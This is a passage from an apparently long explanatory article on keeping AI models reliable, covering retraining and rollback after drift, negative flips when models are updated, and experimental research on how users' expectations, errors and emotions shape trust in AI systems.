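| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database step failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true. When both kinds of change occurred together, assuming that nothing had changed was more accurate than either method. The paper recommends reproducing both changes on old data with known outcomes, which generally gave better estimates. Reproducing them requires records of which database steps failed, and many companies won't have these for every step.

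### Choosing a repair

Recalibration, the easiest repair, adjusts a model's predicted probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. If 15% of the loans that the model rates at 10% risk now end in default, the lender can read 10% as 15%. This corrects for a general rise in defaults, but it doesn't help if the model has started to give risky borrowers lower risk estimates than safe ones.

Retraining can improve the ranking, but it needs recent outcomes, computing power and new tests. In medicine, Xiong and colleagues also cite regulatory hurdles and the cost of expert labelling. Retraining also takes time, and the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready (*When to Retrain*, 2026).

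Many companies retrain on a fixed schedule. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the model will perform in future. A simple case shows how these fit together. Suppose retraining costs R, and the monthly cost of the model's extra mistakes grows by c for every month since it was last retrained. Retraining every T months then costs an average of

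R/T + cT/2

per month, which is lowest when T = √(2R/c). If retraining costs $20,000 and the monthly cost of mistakes grows by $1,600 each month, the lender should retrain every five months. If retraining cost four times as much, it should wait ten.

Real drift is rarely steady, so an owner may do better to retrain when there is evidence that the model needs it than on a fixed schedule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested a program that learned when to update a model and when to wait, even though outcomes arrived late. The program beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, so the timing of the updates mattered as well as their number.

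If an update caused the problem, the quickest repair is usually to roll back to the previous version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and Anthropic reversed its changes to Claude Code. A rollback works only if the owner has kept the old weights, prompts and tool settings, and it also undoes any improvements the update made. If the problem arose because the world changed, the previous version will probably do no better.

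Customers can avoid many unwanted updates by pinning a snapshot, which means asking for a dated version by name. The serving system can still change, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that a provider may modify the model itself to block new ways of bypassing its safeguards. A pinned model's knowledge also becomes more out of date, and the provider will eventually retire it.

While the owner looks for a lasting repair, the model can abstain from doubtful cases and hand them to a person. This helps only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones and staff have time to review the cases. A lender that handles 10,000 applications a month and hands over a tenth of them needs people to review 1,000. Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*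 (2026) therefore leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a separate veto, with a threshold set to limit how many correct answers it blocks.

For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses as the danger increases. The owner might start by logging more of the agent's actions, then pause the agent, require a person's approval, block particular actions or isolate the whole system.

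### Stability at a price

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared several of these repairs on about 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They describe a model's reliability in year t by two numbers, its AUROC, Aₜ, and its expected calibration error, Cₜ. Over T years, they define volatility as the average yearly change in the two:

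V = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ (|Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁|).

They also assign each repair a cost, one unit for recalibration and five for retraining, and aim to keep volatility low without spending too much.

The researchers trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and followed four policies for the next nine years. Under the last policy, they measured how far each year's applicants differed from those of recent years. They did nothing if the difference was small, recalibrated the model if the difference was moderate and calibration was poor, and retrained the model if the difference was large.

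| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Repair when drift triggers it | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. The paper assigns those repairs a cost of seven units, so the policy's total of 12 presumably includes training the first model. The policy achieved about 60% of the AUROC improvement that yearly retraining did, at about a quarter of the cost.

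Recalibrating the model every year improved its calibration on average but made it less stable. Each adjustment used the previous year's outcomes, so it may have fitted short-term noise.

The evidence that the triggered policy is more stable than yearly retraining is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the volatility of the triggered policy (0.026 to 0.069) and yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) almost coincide. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the trigger levels after trying 69 combinations on the same nine years. A neighbouring combination, with one fewer recalibration, had a volatility of 0.0349, which was worse than making no changes, although its average calibration was better. The experiment also assumed that the lender knew each year's defaults in time to act on them, but real lenders don't know them that early.

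Volatility is an awkward target because improvements increase it, and a model that is equally bad every year scores zero. When the researchers counted only the years in which performance got worse, yearly retraining did better, at 0.0138 against 0.0166. A lender that can afford to retrain every year would probably still do so.

### Why a better model can break things

Before releasing a repaired or updated model, the owner has to test it again, and a higher average score is not enough. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly (90%) and the new one answers 920 (92%). If the new model gets 3% of the formerly correct answers wrong, it has made 27 new errors and corrected 47 old ones. Researchers call the 27 new errors negative flips, and the negative flip rate is the probability that the new model is wrong on a question the old one got right. With these two accuracies,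 the rate could be anything from zero to 8.9%, because anywhere from none to all 80 of the new model's errors could be on questions the old one answered correctly.

An update can reduce a model's total errors and still let more of them reach patients. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors, and the update fixes 47 of them but introduces 27 new ones. Doctors using the old model know its weak spot, so they check those cases and catch all 100 errors. After the update, they keep checking the same cases and catch the 53 errors that remain. They miss the 27 new errors, which are in cases the old model got right and nobody checks. Total errors fall from 100 to 80, but the number that reach patients rises from zero to 27.

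Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small, freely downloadable language models and counted negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one programming test, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old one had solved, or at least 8%. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey.

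Some negative flips may be due to chance. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, a second run will miss about 10% of the questions the first run got right. Sheng and Lu avoided most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero. A tester who can't do that can run the old version twice and count how many answers flip without any update.

Developers can try to prevent negative flips or work around them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a way to train an image classifier to keep its old categories well separated when it learns new ones, though it may then learn the new ones less well. Sheng and Lu used warning signals to pick out the riskiest 10% of requests and sent those back to the old model. For one update to Google's Gemma, this repaired 29% of the negative flips on the programming problems and raised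 accuracy by 1.8 points. Two other examples showed no clear gain, because the old model also gave wrong answers to questions the new one would have got right. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a company using this method for a new update would probably do worse.

### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot say why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and receive one diagnosis, then enter the same symptoms for another patient after an update and receive a different one. The newer model may be better on average, but its answer in this case may still be worse. Most explanation tools don't explain the change because they describe only the current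 version.

Hatherley argues that this makes updates more dangerous. Users learn from experience when to rely on a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people working with a model performed much worse after an update and recovered as they learned how the new version behaved. Hatherley expects recovery to take longer if users cannot understand what has changed.

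One objection is that human experts also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of opinion, that people tend to defer to machines, and that one model may affect millions of decisions.

Defenders of updating can also point out that a model may become misleading without being updated, because drift changes where it makes mistakes, with no release date or notice to alert doctors. Hatherley is right that good test results for the model alone are not enough to justify an update, because what matters is how well the doctor and the model perform together. But a hospital can test this before the switch by comparing the decisions doctors make with the old and new versions. It can also show doctors cases in which the model's answer changed. If the drop in performance after an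 update is temporary, better decisions over the following years may outweigh it.

These replies are stronger for occasional, announced updates than for frequent, silent ones, which give users no chance to adjust. Hatherley suggests "update cards" that describe what has changed, but acknowledges that for a model that changes every other day, they would be impractical and could overload users. Developers could also aim for a high compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. The score is 97% in the example with 27 negative flips. Raising it usually means giving up some of the accuracy gain.

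### Change control and the failure log

Reliability engineers manage updates through change control, which means recording each change and repeating the tests it affects. If a company changes the refund tool that its customer-service agent uses, it has to repeat the tests that involve refunds but probably not those for changing an address. If it replaces the model, it has to repeat nearly all the tests. Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves, counting each change the system keeps as a new version that needs independent tests.

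A cautious owner then sends the new version a small share of real requests before releasing it to everyone. This catches common faults, but a small trial cannot rule out rare ones.

Failures after release go into a log. Engineers call the full procedure a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. For the customer-service agent, an entry might record that it refunded a customer in the wrong currency, the amount involved, the model and tool versions, and the cause, which was a missing currency code. It would also record the correction and whether the failure happened again. The log also has to include how much work the agent did. Pan and colleagues point out that public registers of AI incidents lack this information.

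If the corrections work, the failure rate should fall, which engineers call reliability growth. This fall can take a long time to show. Suppose the agent fails 12 times in 40,000 tasks before a correction and four times in 30,000 tasks afterwards. The failure rate has fallen by more than half, but if the correction had done nothing, there would still be about a 12% chance that four or fewer of the 16 failures came after it.

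Pan and colleagues examined whether self-driving cars became more reliable during road tests in California. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI, while Zoox showed no improvement. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently. After allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change, although its cars already had the lowest rate of the four companies. A rate can also fall without any improvement in the software, for example if a company moves its tests to easier roads. The same can happen with an agent if customers start sending simpler requests, so the log should also record what kind of work the agent was doing.

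## How expectations and errors shape perceived reliability

Perceived reliability is how dependable a user believes a system to be. A model's owner may keep a log of its failures, but most users judge it from memory. Their beliefs can differ from its measured record because they see only a few of the model's answers, miss some of its mistakes and start with their own expectations.

### Belief, trust and reliance

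*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a system's output. Beliefs influence trust and trust influences reliance, but reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of tax questions correctly. An accountant believes the figure is 95% and trusts the chatbot, but the firm requires staff to check every answer, so the accountant doesn't rely on it. A colleague believes the figure is 60% and distrusts the chatbot, but copies its answers when a deadline leaves no time to check. Anyone who watched only their behaviour would think the colleague trusted it more.

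Lee and See call a user's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, which is different from the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced in 1997. Misuse means relying on automation when that isn't warranted. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would help, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, which *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises as designers deploying automation in ways that users cannot effectively monitor or manage.

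Trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be a poor guide to which answers to check. If the tax chatbot gets 99% of sums and 61% of legal references right, a user who expects 80% accuracy on both will check too many sums and too few references. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. Trust should also have temporal specificity, meaning that it follows changes in the system, which is hard when a provider updates a model without telling anyone.

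### From expectation to revised belief

Perceived reliability changes in four steps. The user starts with an expectation, sees a result, judges how far it falls short, and revises the expectation.

Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one. Of the next ten answers, six are right. Bayes' rule, the standard for how evidence should change a belief, then amounts to adding the imagined answers to the real ones:

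(9 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 75%.

The firmer a user's expectation, the less new evidence changes it. If a user starts with the equivalent of 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, then sees the model get six out of ten right, their estimate of its reliability falls from 90% to 96/110, or about 87%.

Many errors go unnoticed at the third step, when the user judges the result. If two of the four wrong answers look plausible and the user misses them, the belief falls only to 17/20, or 85%. A user who counts a correct but long-winded answer as a failure makes the opposite mistake. Users' standards can also rise over time, which lowers their opinion of a model that hasn't changed.

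*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared real users with this ideal. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and for each item they either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. Their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires. In the example above, the belief would fall from 90% to about 82% instead of 75%.

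Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher a participant rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next, before seeing any results. Biswas and colleagues consider a complete reset rational, which seems too strict. Success at grammar is some evidence, though weak, that a system is well made, so a small carry-over could be reasonable. Carry-over is harmful when the system does the second task badly, because people who update slowly will continue to overrate it.

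### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Many people seem to expect machines to be almost perfect, so they allow for fewer mistakes from a machine than from a colleague they expect to be right 80% of the time. In experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable version unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

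Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In five studies with 2,367 participants, people forecast either how well business students had done on their course or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

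People made larger errors than the model in every study, on average 15% to 29% larger in predictions about students and 90% to 97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 (83%) saw the model do better. Yet the 741 were among the least likely to choose the model. Even the 610 were less likely to choose it than participants who had never seen its results, although this difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies.

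Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares those who saw no results with those who saw both sets.

| Study | Model: none seen | Model: both seen | Person: none seen | Person: both seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
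| Students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

Confidence in the model fell by about 0.4 points in three of the four studies, while confidence in the person barely changed. Some of the fall was justified, because the model missed by about 23 percentile points on average on the student task, and participants who had never seen it work may have expected much better. But they were wrong to lose confidence only in the model, since the person's errors were larger.

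These results look like an overreaction, while Biswas and colleagues found that people react too little. Both can be true, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured a choice between two options. In their first study, a moderate fall in confidence in the model was enough to bring it level with the human, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. But confidence doesn't fully explain the choices. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen both forecasters chose the model less often than those who had seen neither, even though they still had more confidence in the model than in the human.

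### Algorithm appreciation and what restores use

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported instead that people favoured an algorithm's judgement over a person's. The earlier evidence they describe was mixed. People relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people who imagined being patients were more likely to follow a doctor's advice to have an operation than a computer's. On logic problems, however, people agreed more with the same argument if they thought it came from a computer.

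The type of task explains some of this, since people seem more willing to accept a machine's judgement on questions with a correct answer than on matters of taste. Experience with the machine probably explains more. In all four of Dietvorst and colleagues' comparisons, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in the person. This preference disappeared when participants saw the model make mistakes.

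Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, ran three studies with paid forecasting tasks and found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A modified forecast may be less accurate than the original but still better than one the person would have made alone.

Greater use of an aid is not always an improvement. When Dzindolet and colleagues explained why their aid might err, participants relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Letting users adjust the tone of a chatbot's answers might likewise restore their confidence without correcting any errors.

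### Errors on easy tasks

A mistake on an easy task can make a system look incompetent. Madhavan and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who saw an automated aid miss easy targets trusted it less than people whose aid missed only difficult ones. The first group also disagreed with the aid more on difficult targets.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, looked for the same effect with generative AI. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The bidding rules gave them reason to bid exactly what that chance was worth.

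More errors led to lower bids, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. By a simple calculation, someone who expected the observed success rate to continue and wanted to maximize average earnings would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The actual bids fell less than a third as far, which fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found. Participants also had to write their own prompts, so they may have expected some failures regardless of the tool's record.

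Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones ($0.23 and $0.25). Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were equally easy to learn. People may not mind that it is odd for a tool to fail on simple diagrams if it always does so, because they can predict the failures. Users of real chatbots rarely see ten results sorted so neatly, so this finding contradicts Madhavan and colleagues less than it seems to.

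### Why uneven ability misleads

Language models can solve a hard problem and fail at an easier one of the same kind, because their abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty. People reasonably assume that anyone who can solve the harder problem can also solve the easier one. Yet chatbots that could summarise long texts and use dozens of languages have failed to count the letters in common words.

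Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed how this can make a more capable model less reliable in use. The performance a user experiences from model f is

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. A benchmark fixes these shares in advance. Users choose their questions after forming an opinion of the model.

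Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user of the first model soon discovers its limits, asks only for arithmetic and gets only correct answers. A user of the second sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all of mathematics and asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A third of the answers this user gets are wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can.

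Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements to study how people generalise about what a language model can do. Participants estimated whether a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change, but when it did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. The researchers then used these predictions to work out which questions people would give to various models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models of the time, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a short exchange left people overconfident. The result depends on predicted beliefs, not on observations of people at work. Newer models have fewer gaps in their abilities, but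 users have even less reason to expect the gaps that remain.

People also seem to predict an AI model's behaviour from their own. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

### Early errors and imagined trends

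In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw mostly correct outputs first relied on the system too much, and people who saw errors first underestimated it. Under Bayes' rule, the order of results shouldn't affect a user's belief if the system stays the same. Six right answers followed by four wrong ones should leave the user with the same belief as four wrong answers followed by six right ones.

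Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found much weaker effects. In their first experiment, 359 people checked boxes that a supposed AI had drawn around faces in 40 blurred photographs, and moved any that were in the wrong place. The AI was right 60% of the time for everyone, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The order of the AI's errors had a small effect on how closely participants followed its boxes and none on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. When a second experiment divided the work into two sessions, order had no effect on agreement either.

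One likely reason for the difference is that Pesenti and colleagues' participants checked and corrected every box, while participants in the earlier study chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the outputs. First impressions probably matter most when users can't easily check later outputs, as with a chatbot's answers on an unfamiliar subject.

People can also think a system is getting worse when its accuracy hasn't changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran three experiments in which a system was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes. Participants thought the system was less accurate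 in the third round than in the first, and those who corrected the boxes perceived a greater change for the worse than those who didn't. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

The second and third experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the words behind each decision. This time, participants thought the program became more accurate, though it did not. Whether they gave feedback, and what kind, had no significant effect.

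Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the tasks were. A box around a face is either right or wrong, so correcting it draws attention to the error. Judging which words matter most in a passage is partly subjective, and participants may have come to accept the system's reasoning. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differed in the material and the number of items. Feedback cannot explain the imagined improvement, since participants who gave no feedback also perceived it.

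Honeycutt and colleagues say in their summary that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. But the evidence on trust comes from the group's earlier study, as none of the three experiments found a significant effect on the trust questionnaire.

### Several answers from one model

A chatbot normally shows one answer, which hides how much its answers vary. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether revealing the variation would change users' trust. They gave 19 people one question each and showed them a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same question, and another ten with similar passages highlighted.

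The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on trust, including perceived reliability. With 19 participants, mostly graduate students, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect. The interviews are more informative. Several people treated agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy, and one said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." When the answers disagreed, one participant concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", while another thought the different answers showed how much it knew.

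Agreement among a model's answers can mislead users. In one of the questions, Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of ten GPT-4 answers reproduced in the paper began by naming Keira. A user who went with the majority would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Showing several answers helps users notice that a model is inconsistent, but it cannot reveal a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

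### When the measures disagree

Researchers measure these effects with questionnaires, estimates of accuracy and observations of behaviour, and the results often differ. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy diagrams didn't significantly lower bids but did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI was to them. Pesenti and colleagues found a small change in behaviour but no change in stated opinion.

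A questionnaire can hide a change in perceived reliability if its score also covers other qualities. Honeycutt and colleagues averaged people's agreement with three statements: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow. Someone who finds a system less reliable but easier to follow could give it the same score as before.

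Observed reliance has its own weakness, because relying on a system more is not always better. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80. A user who accepts all its advice makes 80 correct decisions. Another user accepts 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and five of the 20 wrong ones. This user agrees with the AI only 75% of the time but makes 85 correct decisions, because rejecting 15 wrong recommendations more than makes up for rejecting ten correct ones.

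*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure how well people tell good AI advice from bad. It concludes that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In most of the studies, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then could change their minds. This lets researchers count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice. These counts leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, which nobody is likely to catch.

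Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, such as crowd workers, and many gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors rely on an alert appropriately would learn more by testing them on past cases, including some where the alert was wrong.

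## How emotion and attachment shape perceived reliability

Two people who see a system give the same answers can disagree about how dependable it is because they feel differently about it. Psychologists call such feelings "affect", which covers three things. Mood is a passing state that may be unrelated to the system, such as cheerfulness after a funny film. Liking is an attitude towards the system. Emotional reactions are responses to particular events, such as anger when a chatbot loses an hour's work.

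Each of these could bias a user's beliefs differently. The user in the earlier example expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, but it is right only 60% of the time. Suppose a good mood raises the user's starting expectation to 95%, fondness makes them blame their own wording for half of the errors and leave those out, or anger makes them count every error twice. The table shows what the user would then believe in each case.

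| State of the user | Estimate after 10 answers | Estimate after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 75% | 63% |
| Good mood at the start | 77.5% | 63% |
| Liking for the chatbot | 83% | 77% |
| Anger at errors | 62.5% | 46% |

The weights are invented, but they show how the mechanisms differ. A good mood that affects only the starting point soon stops mattering, while liking and anger distort how the user judges every new piece of evidence, so their effect grows with use.

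### Mood and liking in experiments

In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (Merritt, 2011), participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated aid. At five points in the task, Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the aid, and how accurate they thought the aid and they themselves were.

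Happiness increased both trust and liking throughout the task. Liking was the only measure that significantly predicted reliance early on, but trust predicted it later. Neither the machine's perceived accuracy nor the participants' own had a significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

Participants may still have considered accuracy, since a belief about accuracy could affect reliance by changing trust. The evidence about liking is weaker than the evidence about mood because Merritt manipulated mood but only measured liking. Something else, such as a general enthusiasm for machines, could have made people both like the aid and use it.

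Later results are mixed. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people screened X-rays with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Many ignored both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the aid more than the person shifted towards it during the first half of the task, but liking made no significant difference afterwards. In *Investigating the Effect of Trust Manipulations on Affect over Time*, Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a good mood raised trust in a decision aid only in the first of three sessions. That fits the idea that mood matters mainly before people have much evidence about the aid. Merritt found a longer-lasting effect, though the task may have been too short for it to fade.

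The most direct follow-up is *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026), a dissertation that Merritt supervised. It again used an X-ray aid and studied happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear. Shirase induced some of these emotions, but they had no significant relationship with trust or reliance. People's general tendency to trust machines strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at first. No one seems to have published a version of Merritt's experiment that uses a language model, so its findings may not carry over to chatbots.

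### Emotional reactions to a machine's failures

Jessup and colleagues studied the emotions that follow a failure. Each of 97 participants lent money to a partner, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and promised to return the loan with a share of the earnings. The partner was either a man or a small humanoid robot, and the researchers had recorded the partner's performance in advance. Depending on the condition, the partner either always kept its promises or returned less than it had promised in two of the later rounds.

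When the partner kept its promises, participants felt much the same about the man and the robot. When it broke them, negative feelings rose more steeply towards the robot. This resembles the harsh response to a machine's mistakes that Dietvorst and colleagues found. However, the experimenters had warned only the people playing with Rufus that their partner might put its own interests first. Those people may therefore have blamed a shortfall on selfishness, while the others blamed bad luck. Each group also had only 22 to 27 people, and the study measured feelings, not how reliable the partner seemed.

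A driving study, *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, induced emotions in people before they used an in-car assistant. Angry participants agreed less strongly than others that they would feel a loss if they could no longer use it, giving the statement an average rating of 1.29, compared with 2.47 for happy participants and 2.40 for neutral ones. The result comes from one questionnaire item and fewer than 50 people, and someone can miss an assistant without thinking it accurate.

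### Cognitive and affective trust

Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust rests on what a person knows about another's competence and reliability, while affective trust rests on feelings, especially the sense that the other party cares. A patient may have cognitive trust in a brusque surgeon they think is excellent, and affective trust in a kind one they think is mediocre. Perceived reliability belongs mainly to cognitive trust, so a chatbot's warmth would have to affect cognitive trust to make it seem more reliable.

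In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The researchers randomly varied the adviser's picture (a computer or a human photograph), name (a bot number or "David") and writing style (machine-like or friendly). Participants then rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

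The randomised part of the experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that humanlike design lowers perceived risk by raising cognitive and affective trust. None of the design changes had a significant effect on either kind of trust. People who saw the adviser as more human did trust it more, with a coefficient of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust, but this is a correlation. The causation could run the other way, if people who find an adviser competent also come to see it as more human.

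Overall, people who thought the adviser more human also saw slightly more risk in following it. Seeing it as more human was linked to lower perceived risk only through cognitive trust, and this link was weaker among people who said they knew a lot about finance.

The experiment found no effect on trust, but this is not strong evidence that there is none, because the design barely changed how human the adviser seemed. The most humanlike version scored only 0.57 points higher than the most machine-like one on a seven-point scale. Even if the correlation between seeming human and cognitive trust were entirely causal, a difference of that size would raise cognitive trust by only about 0.12 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

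*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation in a survey of 1,343 people in seven countries who use chatbots for emotional support. Those who saw a chatbot as private, personalised and humanlike trusted it more, and those who thought it biased trusted it less. Users did not separate empathy from humanlikeness, so the researchers merged the two into one measure. The link between humanlikeness and trust was stronger in Britain and the United States than in continental Europe.

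Trust predicted how often educated and higher-income people used a chatbot for support. Among older people and those of lower socioeconomic status, trust did not predict use, but practical benefits such as round-the-clock availability did.

All of these figures, including how often people used a chatbot, come from one questionnaire, so they can't show whether warmth creates trust or whether people who already trust a chatbot describe it more warmly. The survey also left out anyone who had tried a chatbot for support and given up. It mostly measured whether people felt safe confiding in a chatbot, which is little evidence of whether the advice is good. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after a 20-minute session but were no better off two to three weeks later.

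### Whether a humanlike manner raises trust at all

The largest experiment suggests that, in ordinary conversation, it does not. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and its sociability. The humanlike presentation included a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times. Sociability meant warmth, empathy and interest in the user.

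Together, the two changes made the chatbot seem more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. People also wrote more to it. But they did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, the ratings closest to perceived reliability.

Participants played a game with real stakes, which measured trust by how many of 100 points they entrusted to the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which is better evidence of no effect than a non-significant result alone. However, the game is a limited measure of perceived reliability, because the choice depends on whether a player expects a fair return, and someone could expect that from a chatbot and still doubt its facts.

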